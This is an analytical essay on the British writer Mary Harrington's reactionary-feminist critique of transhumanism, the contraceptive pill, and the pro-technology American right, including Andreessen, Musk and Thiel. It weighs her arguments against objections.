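# Mary Harrington on the tech right, accelerationism and transhumanism

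## Who is Mary Harrington, and why does she say transhumanism has already begun?

Mary Harrington is a British writer on feminism, technology and politics. She has written for the online magazine UnHerd since 2019 and is now a contributing editor there. She named her position "reactionary feminism" in a 2021 essay for First Things, an American religious journal, and set it out at length in her 2023 book, *Feminism Against Progress*. Much of this work concerns transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond normal human biology. Harrington thinks transhumanism began around 1960 with the contraceptive pill, though people usually discuss it as a prospect. Her later quarrel with the technology founders and investors who have joined the political right stems from this belief. She sees them as continuing a project that conservatives ought to resist.

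She was once on the optimists' side. In the early 2000s she lived in communes, went by Sebastian for a time and founded a technology start-up with friends. She told McBain (2023), in *Mary Harrington*, a profile for the New Statesman, that they all expected to get "filthy, stinking rich" and save the world. The company failed in the 2008 crash. Later she had a daughter, and found that a mother who wakes moments before her baby does cannot easily think of herself as a separate, self-directing individual. She told Morello, in *The Reactionary Feminist Fight against Cyborg Theocracy*, that her book grew out of that discovery.

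Harrington calls the faith she lost Progress Theology, the belief that history has a right side and that things can go on getting better forever. In an extract from the book, Plough's *Counting the Cost of Progress* (2023), she describes it as more or less religious, and cites the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, who considers liberalism "an imperfectly secularized offshoot of Christianity". She grants that some things have improved, but argues that believers choose a measure and then leave out the harms. In her view, three centuries of Western enrichment look like progress only to someone who ignores slavery, colonial plunder and environmental damage. This is a good argument against the idea that history moves in a single line from bad to good, but a weaker one against the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *Enlightenment Now* (2018) is her main example. Pinker's statistics show less famine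 and war than before, and he can accept Harrington's reply that war and hunger persist.

### The Pill as the first transhumanist technology

People often cite feminism as proof of progress, which made it an awkward case for Harrington, who wanted to keep feminism but reject the idea of progress. She explained in the National Catholic Register's *Mary Harrington on Feminism, Motherhood, and the Myths of Progress* that she did this by retelling the women's movement as a series of responses to new technology.

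Harrington argues that before industrialization, most women worked in subsistence households while minding their children. Factories then took work out of the home, and mothers had to choose between earning and caring. In an essay that reappeared in Tea at Trianon's *Feminism and Identity in the Transhuman Age* (2025), she uses the economic historian Karl Polanyi's terms to say that the individual replaced the household as the basic economic unit. In response, "feminists of care" defended the worth of domestic life, while "feminists of freedom" wanted to enter the market on the same terms as men. Because pregnancy put women at a disadvantage in the market, the feminists of freedom came to depend on the Pill and legal abortion, and with these they won out over the feminists of care.

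The starting point of Harrington's history is open to question. According to a sympathetic reviewer's summary in The Upheaval, a Substack newsletter, she holds that mutual dependence in the old household made mutual respect the general norm. But people can depend on each other while one is largely subordinate to the other. Under English common law, a wife's earnings and movable goods belonged to her husband until Parliament changed the rule in the late nineteenth century.

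Harrington distinguishes the Pill from earlier medicine. She says medicine up to 1960 was ameliorative, meaning that doctors tried to put right something that had gone wrong with a body. The Pill, in her view, interrupts a healthy function for the sake of individual freedom. In remarks that UnHerd published, Harrington (2023) defined transhumanism as the view that human nature has no special cultural or political status and that people have a moral duty to improve on it with technology. She said nearly every adult woman in the developed world now implicitly accepts that full personhood depends on technologies that interrupt her fertility. By that definition, she argued, nearly every such woman is "a transhumanist", and we fail to notice only because this is so common.

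Elsewhere she speaks of cyborgs, meaning people whose idea of themselves depends on a machine or a drug. In The Upheaval's *Mary Harrington on Female Elites, Post-Liberalism, and our Cyborg Age*, she says the cyborg age began in the 1960s, when contraception seemed to remove the limits of the body and computing seemed to remove those of the mind. She told Morello that women were the first to yield to it.

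Parts of Harrington's argument are open to challenge. Vaccination looks like an earlier case of improving on a healthy body, but she could answer that a vaccine helps the body do what it already does, which is resist disease. Sterilisation is harder for her to explain, because surgeons were ending healthy fertility decades before the Pill, sometimes at the patient's own wish. Barrier contraceptives are older still. Many women also take the Pill for heavy or painful periods, which is ameliorative medicine. And a woman can use a drug without holding any view about the status of human nature, so taking the Pill is weak evidence that she holds a transhumanist creed. Harrington's claim that women's equal standing depends on technology survives these objections. The reviewer in The Upheaval illustrates it with a United Nations report that calls choosing "the number and spacing" of one's children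 a fundamental human right. Before reliable contraception, hardly anyone could have exercised such a right without long abstinence, so if women's equal standing rests on that right, it rests partly on a technology.

### Enclosure and the cyborg theocracy

Harrington explains what happened next by comparing it to the enclosure of English farmland. Under the Inclosure Acts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landowners fenced off common land, and buying and selling replaced the customs that had governed its use. Since the Pill, she told Morello, we have done the same to the human body. In her account, customs grow up to manage the limits that a natural fact places on people. When a technology lifts those limits, the customs lose their purpose and "the market moves in". The natural fact remains, but it becomes a matter of supply and demand. Men and women still want somewhat different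 things from sex, in her view, but they now meet in a "sexual marketplace" where each treats the other's wants as an opportunity or a weakness.

Harrington uses "cyborg theocracy" to describe the moral and political order that grows out of the belief that people are freest when technology secures their freedom. She gave the feminist version of this belief in the Washington Examiner's *How 'cyborg feminism' confuses technology with women's progress* (2023), as an idea of freedom "inseparable from the technologies that make it possible". The word "theocracy" refers to how people defend the belief. Supporters of abortion used to say it should be "safe, legal, and rare", a grave necessity. Now, she says, they treat it almost as a sacrament. She admits that the phrase is a borrowed meme. It would be absurd as a description of a government, but it does identify a real change of tone in one part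 of the abortion debate.

She extends the idea to commercial surrogacy and, most contentiously, to medical transition, which she opposes. She describes transgender people not as conspirators but as "canaries in the coalmine", estranged from their bodies by a culture that spends its time online. In an interview with Trinko (2023), *Did the Pill and the Digital World Fuel Transgenderism?*, she pointed out that cross-sex identification among the young rose as smartphones spread, and said this was no coincidence. The timing alone is weak evidence of a cause, and she offers little more in the interview. She also argues that biotechnology companies stand to gain if the public stops believing in a "human normal", because they cannot sell far-reaching changes to the body until then. Her later writing relies heavily on this notion of a normal human form, which she defends with Aristotle's idea of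 formal cause.

### The debate with Elise Bohan

In January 2023 UnHerd staged a debate between Harrington and Elise Bohan, an AI ethicist at Oxford who wrote *Future Superhuman*. Bohan wants to end ageing, sickness and involuntary death, which she calls the "tragedies of reality". According to a 2022 Guardian profile, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Beyond our 'ape-brained meat sacks'*, she thinks this project has already begun, will change minds and bodies within our lifetimes, and is necessary for humanity to survive in perpetuity.

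So the two agreed on the starting point, and Harrington opened by congratulating Bohan on having won, but she disputed how well it had turned out. She said that six decades of the Pill amount to a trial of transhumanism, and that the benefits had arrived "asymmetrically". Women with money and education do fairly well in the sexual marketplace, while poor and trafficked women are far more likely to be sold in it. She expected other technologies to go the same way. A cure for ageing would be ruinously expensive and would help the rich consolidate their power. If it required tissue or plasma from other people, poorer people would be the ones selling it.

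The forecast about ageing does not follow from the Pill, which is cheap and which the British health service has supplied free since the 1970s. Surrogacy and the trade in human eggs are much better precedents for it, because one person's freedom then depends on using another person's body. Her argument is strongest for technologies of that sort and barely applies to a pill that a factory can make by the billion.

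Harrington's second argument was against relying on moral safeguards to deal with all this. The safeguards, she said, come from humanism, the view that human beings have a special worth, and transhumanists are attacking that view. If people are "ape-brained meatsacks", in Bohan's phrase, why object to a market in organs, or to engineering the masses to be docile? A transhumanist could easily answer that these things are wrong because they hurt or coerce someone, whatever species that someone belongs to. Harrington would say that a concern for freedom and kindness is left over from humanism and won't outlast it. That is a prediction about culture, and sixty years of contraception don't show whether it is right.

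Bohan returned to the argument in *Going, Gone*, her review of Harrington's book for the *Feminist Against Progress Symposium* in Fairer Disputations. She agreed that cheap sex and disposable relationships have flourished and that the freedom isn't making anyone happy, but she thought Harrington had mistaken symptoms for causes. In her view, the next stage of human history will depend on the rise of machine intelligence, which nobody really chose and nobody can pause, rather than on arguments about contraception.

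Harrington wavers on this. In the Plough extract she writes that "our assent to this regime is voluntary", yet she told the audience at the debate that she did not think anyone could reverse transhumanism. She called for resisting it by holding on to a humanist idea of the person and defending the people it harms.

### The critique from the left

Both allies and critics of Harrington call her a post-liberal. Post-liberals believe that liberalism, in pursuing individual freedom and economic growth, uses up goods such as family and faith that it cannot replace. In the United States the word has mostly been used by Catholic conservatives, whereas in Britain it began with intellectuals close to the Labour Party. Harrington also uses it more loosely, saying that all politics is now post-liberal because the factions compete over which morals to enforce and no longer over whether to enforce any.

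That British origin is part of what bothers Jones and Klemperer (2023), who reviewed the book for the centre-left journal Renewal in *Liberalism's own monster*. They find Harrington original and often insightful, and take her success as a sign that the American right has adopted British post-liberalism. They make three main criticisms of the book. It offers a false choice between liberals who will use any technology for self-fulfilment and conservatives who want to ban abortion, ignoring socialists who object to big technology companies. It describes a civilisational disaster but recommends changes in personal habits: give up the Pill, avoid casual sex, marry young and stay married. Finally, Harrington calls abortion the "metaphysical keystone" of the cyborg theocracy but declines to support restricting it, which helps abortion's opponents without committing her to their position.

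The last charge is the weakest. Harrington told Morello that Nicolae Ceaușescu's prohibition in Romania had nightmarish results, and it isn't evasive to say that a practice is harmful but banning it is worse. She also doesn't want to reverse modernity, as the reviewers suggest she does. She writes in the Plough extract that she has no wish to lose her vote or her job, and she sees some hope for mothers in remote work.

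The reviewers are right that Harrington lacks a programme. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Reactionary Feminist vs. the Meat Legos*, a review from the right, also notes that her plan concerns "the small scale". Bohan asked how her remedies would scale up, and the friendly reviewer in The Upheaval wondered whether they were radical enough. Harrington does propose making marriage "the smallest possible unit of resistance" to the market, with husband and wife working together from home. Schliesser (2023), in *Mary Harrington on sex and the Pill, part II*, compares this with the traditional family that the conservative writer Yoram Hazony defends against the nuclear one. But her model only suits households that can afford it. She told Morello that her side also needs a "concrete game plan" for taking and using power, but did not supply one.

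The charge of false choice is the most serious, although Jones and Klemperer make her sound more conventionally right-wing than she is. Schliesser (2023), also writing from outside the right, notes in *Mary Harrington on the Family* that she cites Polanyi with approval and rails against Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek, and places her close to a culturally traditional social democracy. A social democrat could accept most of what she says about markets in bodies and still ask why she blames the technology. In much of the United States a couple may pay a woman to carry their child, and American companies pay donors for plasma. Britain has the same medicine, but its law forbids commercial surrogacy and its donors give blood and plasma unpaid. Whether a market develops seems to depend a good deal on whether legislators allow it. Harrington's enclosure argument treats the market as following from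 the technology, so it doesn't explain this difference well.

### The right that wants more technology

She aimed her book mostly at progressives, but she already saw the same faith on the right. When Morello suggested that young conservatives had stopped confusing innovation with moral progress, she told him he was not spending enough time online. Some of them dreamed of interplanetary ships and colonies. She described to him one version of the right's future in which "techno-despots" ruled private states and innovation went on forever.

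The tech right is the mature, well-funded form of this. The term covers technology founders and investors, such as Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, who support right-wing politics and fast technological growth. They share many of the post-liberals' enemies, including progressive university administrators and corporate diversity departments, but do not share the post-liberals' doubts about growth.

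Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its followers want companies to develop technology, especially artificial intelligence, as fast as they can, and they regard most caution as a threat to human flourishing. Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the best-known statement of this view, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in October 2023. The manifesto is a long list of declarations, most beginning "We believe". Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology causes, and that slowing AI down will cause deaths. He lists sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle among the ideas he calls enemies. Harrington later wrote a reply.

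## Why does she think the tech right's projects defeat themselves?

Harrington's fullest reply to the tech right is *Imago DEI* (2024), an essay for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. The title puns on imago dei, the doctrine that God made human beings in his own image, and DEI, the corporate and university diversity, equity and inclusion programmes that the American right has campaigned against. Harrington uses "imago DEI" to mean bioegalitarianism, the use of technology to remove natural differences between bodies in the name of equality. She argues that the technologists who most dislike DEI will end up producing a biological version of it if they try to remake human beings. She calls their outlook Right-modernism, a right-wing enthusiasm for growth, innovation and mastery of nature, including human nature.

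She doesn't number her premises, but they run roughly like this:

1. Conservatives have to believe that things have a nature and a purpose, because otherwise there is nothing in particular to conserve.
2. Modern science and technology depend on setting both ideas aside and treating the world as material that people may rearrange.
3. Medicine held on to both ideas for longer, because a doctor cannot call a body ill without some idea of a healthy one. The Pill was the first mainstream treatment to drop them.
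4. Right-modernists now want to change the human form itself, for the sake of excellence, growth or power.
5. People judge excellence by values that come from the human form, so anyone who succeeds in rewriting the form loses the standard that made it a success.
6. An engineered elite would also provoke a mass egalitarian movement bent on stripping differences away.
7. Right-modernism therefore ends in the formless equality it opposes, unless its followers accept a stable human nature.

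### Kittens, Ockham and doctors

Aristotle thought there were four kinds of explanation for why a thing is as it is. For the cat that Harrington describes purring on her lap, the material cause is the stuff it consists of, and the efficient cause is whatever brought it into existence. Its formal cause, or eidos, is the form that makes it a cat, which she offers as the ancient explanation of why "kittens never grow up to be dogs". Its final cause, or telos, is the end towards which it develops, so a kitten's telos is to become a cat. Thomas Aquinas adapted the scheme to Christianity by treating the forms as ideas in the mind of God.

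In Harrington's telling, William of Ockham objected that reason cannot establish that such forms and purposes exist, and that we shouldn't posit things without a reason. His more serious objection was that having to create according to eternal templates would limit God's freedom. Later thinkers kept the material and efficient causes but dropped the formal and final ones. Once people no longer believed nature had forms or purposes they had to respect, they felt free to take it apart and use it. Harrington thinks conservatives have never come to terms with this. They defend traditions out of habit while welcoming the technologies that dissolve them, and then, as the political scientist Jon Askonas has argued, they blame the left for the result.

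The history is compressed. Ockham denied that a universal "cat" exists outside the mind, but he still thought each particular cat had a form, and it was mostly seventeenth-century philosophers who rejected forms. A more serious problem is that a biologist can explain the kitten by the genes it inherits, without assuming a template that existed before the animal.

Harrington has a better case in medicine. "Do no harm" means little without a picture of health, and she argues that "normal reproductive function" makes no sense unless one knows what sex is for. But health can be defined without Aristotle. The philosopher Christopher Boorse defined it as functioning that contributes to survival and reproduction and is statistically typical of a species for a given age and sex. On his definition a fertile woman is healthy and the Pill is not a cure, and Harrington's account of medicine requires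 no more than that. She partly concedes this when she says that human nature must serve as a working premise "whatever the specifics or ontology". However, a statistical norm gives no reason to treat the normal form as sacred. For that she relies on imago dei, which not everyone on the right accepts. Some Christians also read it differently, and Thiel defends remaking humanity on Christian grounds.

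### Andreessen on nature, Musk on fatherhood

Harrington takes Andreessen's line "We believe in nature, but we also believe in overcoming nature" as a sign that he and his allies consider it "open season" on the human form. She grants that he doesn't sound hostile to humanity, but she doubts whether "human" can remain a stable idea if people treat normal human features as frontiers to conquer. She also notices that he paraphrases the Futurist Manifesto of 1909, in which the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti celebrated aggression and machinery and promised to destroy moralism and feminism.

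The line doesn't support so strong a reading. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen next says that lightning no longer frightens us because it "works for us". He seems to mean the nature outside us, such as cold, darkness and weather. Under the alarming heading "Becoming Technological Supermen", he recommends technical education, practical skills and teamwork. He even claims to hold what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the Constrained Vision, which for Andreessen means "taking people as they are". R. R. Reno, the editor of First Things, shares some of Harrington's unease about the manifesto, particularly its talk of humans as the "apex predator". But according to Religion Watch's *Uneasy marriage between high-tech and religious traditionalism?*, he thinks religious conservatives and the technologists share the constrained vision.

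Lines she doesn't quote are better evidence for her reading. Andreessen promises a superior way "of being" as well as of living, and he expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will expand human capabilities "to unimagined heights". Someone who hopes for that is unlikely to regard present human limits as fixed. But he doesn't make clear whether the change would happen in people's bodies or in their tools.

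Harrington uses Musk to show what money already buys. She compares him with Corey Briskin and Nicholas Maggipinto, who sued in New York for the fertility coverage that heterosexual couples receive. In her view, a conservative who accepts the Pill has no firm ground for opposing them, because if doctors may interrupt a woman's healthy fertility when it is inconvenient, it is hard to say why they may not "cure" the natural inability of two men to have a baby. Musk, who had 12 known biological children when she wrote, some through surrogacy or sperm donation, did not need a lawsuit. She suggests that a Right-modernist who admires will and ambition would see nothing wrong with pushing the bounds of nature, but would be offended by people of middling income using the courts to get what they lack the power to get for themselves.

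She doesn't quote anyone who thinks this, so she is guessing about a type of person. The Musk example shows that wealth determines who can have a child by surrogacy in much of America. It shows much less about rewriting human nature, because surrogacy changes who carries a child, but the child is still an ordinary human being.

### Losing the standard of success

To illustrate the wish to change the child, Harrington discusses "designer babies" and a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which she takes from Bohan's book. Bostrom's suggestion relies on in-vitro gametogenesis, a technique for making eggs and sperm from other cells of the body. A laboratory could create embryos, pick those with the most promising genes for intelligence, make new eggs and sperm from their cells, and repeat the process, so that several generations of selection take place before a child is born.

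Harrington argues that the breeders begin with a human standard of excellence, valuing intelligence because people already value it in one another, but then measure their success by how far they have moved away from the existing human being. Our values depend on the kind of creature we are, so a very different creature would probably have different values and might not see its own superintelligence as an improvement. "Success thus invalidates its own original rationale," she writes, and the only grounds left for the project are power and desire. She credits this last point to C. S. Lewis, who argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that people who step outside all inherited values to redesign humanity have only their own impulses to guide them.

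This argument would be strong if changing the template meant changing all of it at once. Parents who chose the embryo with the best prospects for memory would get a child well within the human range, who would still dislike pain and want friends. That child could judge the next proposed change by mostly the same values as the parents. Evolution has already changed the template piece by piece. Most adults once could not digest milk, but the ability spread in populations that kept cattle over roughly the last ten thousand years. Doctors there now treat it as normal and still have a concept of health.

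Harrington could reply that each generation might approve of the next small change, yet the last generation might be something the first would have found horrible. That is a fair worry and a good reason to prefer reversible changes, but it doesn't show that the project defeats itself. A reason for doing something is still a reason even if the people it produces disagree with it. Parents may send a daughter to university because they value learning, and she may come home with values they dislike and a low opinion of university, but her opinion doesn't settle whether they were right to send her.

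Her argument seriously weakens one kind of transhumanism, which holds that our successors will have values we cannot imagine and that this will be wonderful. If that judgment rests on a human standard, then the human standard still governs the project, and if it rests on some other standard, nobody alive can vouch for it.

Two smaller steps in Harrington's argument fail. First, she equates "power and desire" without ordering values with "undifferentiated formlessness". But a ruthless elite with no standards could breed people into sharply distinct castes, which would be horrible and the reverse of egalitarian. Second, she cites the negative correlation between IQ and fertility as a hint that breeding for intelligence could have unexpected side effects. But in an endnote she lists women's employment, urbanisation and economic incentives among the explanations for that correlation. Those are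 facts about how intelligent people live now, and they give little reason to expect a biological side effect.

### Would there be a backlash?

Her other argument is political. If biotechnology produced a superior class of people, Harrington expects that everyone outside it would count as subhuman, which the French theorist Paul Virilio called "super-racism". The bioegalitarian left would respond with an equally aggressive campaign against difference, which would end up reducing everyone to "bare life", the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's term for people whom the authorities treat merely as living bodies. She calls this outcome inevitable.

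She considers two ways the backlash might not happen. The engineered class might be too powerful to care what everyone else thought, or its arrival might wipe out the Christian egalitarianism on which the left still draws. She says that some fringe Right-modernists hope for something like this, and American Reformer's *We Can Fight the Left without Repaganizing* does describe a "vitalist" or "pagan" part of the online right that wants to give up imago dei and assert that people are fundamentally unequal. She answers that keeping the technology for an elite would do nothing about the loss of form. This repeats her argument about standards, so her prediction of a backlash adds nothing to her case against an elite strong enough to ignore one.

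Her evidence for this is thin. The nearest thing to a precedent in the essay is the Covid lockdowns, which she presents as a large-scale instance of imago DEI. Agamben accused governments of treating people as units of contagion, and she says that much of the left accepted that description and approved. But nobody imposed lockdowns to pull down a biological elite, and in Britain a Conservative government ordered them.

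Her own history of the left suggests a different forecast, that the left would respond to genetic enhancement by demanding it on the public health service. When industry impoverished English workers, she says, reformers asked for poor relief and regulation, and after the Pill feminists asked for child care and legal abortion. Briskin and Maggipinto want insurers to pay for a technology that others already get. Harrington might call a demand for public enhancement bioegalitarianism too, with some reason, but it would spread the engineers' idea of excellence rather than abolish it.

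She also says that resistance to improving on human physiology has tended to come from the right. The American fight over embryonic stem cells in 2001 fits that remark. The Lamp's *Homo Biotechnicus* recalls that pro-life conservatives resisted the research, while Democrats presented themselves as the defenders of scientific progress. This evidence doesn't rule out a left-wing revolt against a genetically superior class, since no such class has ever existed, but it does make calling such a revolt "inevitable" much too confident.

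### Steroids, exoskeletons and brain chips

Harrington wants conservatives and Right-modernists to agree to judge an intervention by whether it cures or adjusts a person with reference to the shared human form, or attacks that form. She does not want to ban enhancement as such. Her test case is the Enhanced Games, a sporting competition that permits doping and that Thiel and the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan helped fund. She thinks steroids arguably count as the pursuit of human excellence "more or less" within that form, but that grafting a robotic exoskeleton onto a sprinter would attack it.

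When she wrote, the Games were still a proposal. The founder, Aron D'Souza, said he wanted to "redefine human limits", according to Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport but the results looked* (2026). The first Games took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, and Muller (2026), in *Enhanced Games*, reports that 38 of the 42 competitors had doped under medical supervision. The 22 events produced one world-record performance, which the sport's governing body will not recognise. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record, but he wore a "supersuit" that the Olympics banned long ago, so it is hard to know how much the drugs contributed. Three athletes who said they had taken no drugs won their events, according to Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games*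 (2026). One of them, the sprinter Fred Kerley, won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, slower than his personal best of 9.76.

The parent company went public that month at a valuation of $1.2 billion, and its shares soon lost almost half their value. In November its chief executive told investors that he planned to cut the next Games from six hours to three, with fewer athletes and a sports budget of about $20 million (Edgeman, 2026, *Enhanced Group Bets on Live Entertainment With Deal for 77% Stake*). None of this has harmed the human template. The main critics, including anti-doping agencies and sports doctors, complained about health risks and short-cuts rather than inequality, so the Games offer no early sign of the backlash Harrington predicts, though enhancing a few dozen swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters is very different from creating a master race.

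Harrington's verdict on steroids is hard to reconcile with her verdict on the Pill. Large doses of testosterone suppress a man's sperm production so strongly that researchers have tried it as a male contraceptive. If the Pill breaks with the human form by interrupting a healthy function, so does a male sprinter's doping. Harrington could answer that the sprinter wants strength, which people have always admired, and doesn't intend the infertility. But then she would be judging the treatment by its purpose, and many women take the Pill for purposes people have always admired, such as caring properly for the children they already have.

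The test also allows more than it seems to. She calls genetic screening of embryos for disease "broadly restorative", although it doesn't restore anyone to health. Couples use it to choose which embryo to implant, and a clinic can use much the same procedure to select for intelligence.

Even so, the test gives her an answer to one complaint about critics of technology. Dee (2026), in *The arrogance of the tech-skeptics*, writes that their framework is so primitive that "it can't distinguish between a cochlear implant and a Neuralink chip", the brain implant made by Musk's company. Dee is criticising the English writer Paul Kingsnorth and his circle, and she does not name Harrington. She does ask whether hormonal birth control is really a threat to what it means to be human. The view that it is one is close to Harrington's, but Dee does not attribute it to anyone in particular.

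Harrington's distinction is easy to apply to a cochlear implant, which passes because it gives a deaf person some of the hearing that is normal for human beings. Neuralink is harder to place because the same chip has two uses. The company's first trial aims to "restore autonomy to people with paralysis", according to Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, and that use passes too. Musk also wants the chips to help people keep pace with superintelligent AI, as Olson explains in *Boosting your brain with a chip carries a price*, and that use presumably fails. Emma Waters, an analyst at Heritage, draws the same line in *A Chip Cannot Renew the Mind* (2026), where she separates healing "what is broken" from enhancing "what is already whole". Even Harrington's exoskeleton, which she thought indisputable, would be judged differently on someone who could not walk.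 Her test therefore classifies uses rather than devices. A doctor could apply it to one patient at a time, but a legislator would find it harder, because a company that wins approval for healing has already built most of what it needs for enhancement.

### How far the argument reaches AI

Harrington mentions artificial general intelligence once, in a list of Right-modernist projects that might threaten imago dei, alongside gene-editing for intelligence and "cheating death". Every case she works through is biotechnology, and her main argument doesn't transfer easily to AGI. Building an intelligent machine leaves the human body as it was, so people can still judge the machine by human values, and they may well conclude that nobody should build it.

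Harrington's claim is stronger where people cite AI as the reason to alter human beings, as Musk does when he promotes brain chips. According to MercatorNet's *Are you just an ‘ape-brained meatsack’*, the fear that clever machines will make us obsolete also motivates Bohan's case for upgrading humanity. Someone who accepts an implant for that reason is using machines' abilities as the standard for a good human mind, which is close to what Harrington warns about. Musk could reply that he only wants people to survive, which is as human a value as any other.

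Harrington does not appear to have written about effective accelerationism by name. Her closest link to it is Andreessen, whose manifesto includes the line "We believe in accelerationism". She takes her epigraph from "Gender Acceleration", a 2018 text by the pseudonymous trans activist Nyx Land, who predicts that acceleration will end in a "sexless, genderless slime swarmachine". Harrington calls this an extreme and fantastical picture of where bioegalitarianism leads.

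Nyx Land's text is a poor guide to e/acc. It appeared more than three years before the pseudonymous Beff Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Xenogothic's *Cyberfeminist Beginnings, Cyberfeminist Ends* (2020) describes the "feminist horrorism" of the blogging scene Nyx Land belonged to. Both Andreessen and the 2018 bloggers borrowed from an older accelerationist philosopher, the similarly named Nick Land. But e/acc's followers chiefly want the government to deregulate the technology industry, especially AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology, according to RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026), and a government could do all of that without anyone altering a human body.

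## Does she oppose rule by technology magnates?

Harrington objects to what the tech right wants to build, but she is much more ambivalent about its leaders holding power. She thinks electoral democracy is being replaced, and that rule by rich individuals may be better than the most likely alternative. She first reached this conclusion in an UnHerd article about Peter Thiel in July 2022, and has returned to it in later writing on Elon Musk and on kings.

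Harrington (2022) met Thiel at Stanford, where both were teaching a week-long seminar called "The Machine Has No Tradition". They talked after he led a four-hour session on the French thinker René Girard. Thiel co-founded PayPal, was the first outside investor in Facebook and started the data company Palantir. That year he was also backing J. D. Vance and Blake Masters for the Senate. Harrington wanted to learn how he saw his project, and most of her article is his account of it.

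### Thiel's case that progress has stalled

Thiel believes that technological progress largely stopped in the mid-twentieth century, except in computing. He told Harrington there had been "limited progress in the world of atoms", meaning things like faster aircraft and longer lives. He also said that phones distract people from noticing. He describes the slowdown as a slow victory for the Club of Rome, a group founded in 1968 on the belief that growth cannot go on forever.

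Thiel sees much the same social damage as post-liberals such as the political theorist Patrick Deneen, but he blames the lack of growth rather than the pursuit of it. Most institutions depend on growth, he said, and "when the growth stops, they lie and they become sociopathic". His example was universities, where student numbers rise while the number of paid posts falls. Harrington asked whether much of what looks like a new ideology there is office politics among academics competing for jobs, and he agreed.

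He also thinks some recorded growth is an accounting trick. When a homemaker takes a job and hires someone to mind her child, the statistics show three jobs instead of one, although she was already minding the child. This is close to Harrington's complaint that believers in progress choose a measure and leave out the losses. But counting child care that was previously unpaid explains only part of the growth, because much of what the mother produces in her new job is additional.

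The broader claim is overstated too. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, but American life expectancy rose from about 70 years in 1960 to nearly 79 in 2019. It had risen by roughly twenty years in the first half of the twentieth century, so progress on that measure has slowed but not stopped.

### Is a fixed human nature a Christian idea?

Harrington asked how people could keep their humanity when technology can change so much. To her, Thiel seemed to find the question largely academic. He said that an unchanging human nature is a classical idea rather than a Christian one, that the word "nature" never occurs in the Old Testament, and that Christian concepts are "more things like grace or original sin". For him, Christianity is about history moving forward. He concluded that a Christian should criticise transhumanism for being "not radical enough", because it would transform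 bodies and leave souls alone.

Harrington relies on imago dei, the doctrine that humans are made in God's image, to defend the human form. Thiel cites Christianity for the opposite conclusion, which is awkward for her because he has a point. Paul told the Corinthians that "we shall all be changed", and Christians have traditionally hoped for a transformed body as well as a saved soul.

Still, the absence of the word "nature" from the Old Testament proves little. Genesis describes God making living things according to their kinds and human beings in his own image. The New Testament does use the Greek word for nature, and since the Council of Chalcedon in 451 most churches have taught that Christ has both a divine and a human nature, which is hard to state without some idea of human nature. Christians also usually expect God to bring about the change they hope for, and someone who believes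 that can accept everything Thiel says about grace and still refuse a brain implant. So Harrington can defend her limits on Christian grounds, but she has to argue for her reading of Christianity, because a Christian technologist may not share it.

Harrington's best challenge to Thiel in the interview was that many historians trace the decline of Christianity to the sort of scientific enquiry he wants to revive. Thiel replied that mass belief in Britain collapsed between the 1950s and 1980, as the empire ended, and that faith does well in expanding societies. He admitted that he was unsure what caused what, and the coincidence of dates doesn't show it.

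According to Fortune (2026), he gave private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025, repeated them near the Vatican the following March, and has co-written two essays on the subject for First Things, which also publishes Harrington.

Harrington hopes to revive Aristotle's forms and purposes, but Thiel also said that if people stop believing science and technology are heading somewhere, they won't return to medieval ideas of purpose. Instead, he said, "we become fully epicurean." Three years later, Harrington described how people might return to those ideas.

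### On the side of Caesar

At the end of the article, Harrington compares Thiel with Lorenzo de' Medici, the Florentine banker, statesman and patron of the arts. She says that writers could speak truth to power only while a paying audience supported them, and that few can live that way now. Most depend on the concerns of the rich and powerful, she argues, so it would be "absurd to pretend" that she could hold Thiel to an objective standard. This candid admission helps explain why she challenges him so little. But she does not say that Thiel pays her, and a writer does not need a private income to check a claim about life expectancy.

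She then says she has come to suspect that democracy was "a flash in the pan" and that an older, more feudal kind of power is returning. The alternative to lords may be what she calls the swarm, decentralised rule in which no identifiable person decides anything. She suggests it might resemble "Chinese Communist AI", which Thiel had named as one of Europe's possible futures. She considers the swarm hostile to culture and to human beings, whereas lords at least patronise the arts. She therefore considers rule by magnates "far from the worst option", and says people who mourn liberalism may find themselves, "however ambivalently, on the side of Caesar".

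Harrington had drawn this contrast three months earlier, in an April 2022 column written when Musk bid for Twitter. She argued that his critics minded less about free speech than about one man having sole authority over the site. She named the two sides that December, after Musk gave journalists internal emails about Twitter's suppression of a New York Post story on Hunter Biden's laptop. Under "swarmism", she wrote, officials push decisions onto procedures or machines so that nobody is accountable. "Caesarism" looks much the same at lower levels, but named people make the important decisions, with all their partiality and mistakes.

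Twitter is a poor example of a swarm, because it had a named person in charge well before Musk bought it. Harrington repeats a source's remark that "no one had the guts to reverse" the policy behind the suppression, but Twitter changed it within two days, and Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, said publicly that blocking the links had been wrong.

In the same column she declined to support Musk as Caesar. She wrote that she had little appetite for giving power to "a transhumanist billionaire who wants to implant microchips in human brains", and that the alternative to the swarm "isn't much better. It's just more human."

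By January 2025 her tone had softened. Harrington (2025) described Musk as a kind of "grand duke", ranking above princes and below kings, who had tipped the American election to Donald Trump and was now challenging British politicians. He was attacking the prime minister, Keir Starmer, over the grooming gangs scandal, and had said that Nigel Farage "doesn't have what it takes" to lead the Reform party after Farage distanced himself from the activist Tommy Robinson. Harrington granted that Musk's influence was "obviously extra-democratic", but said that progressive billionaires draw far less complaint when they meddle. She called him a "visionary engineer" and thought he might understand that elites cannot ignore the people below them.

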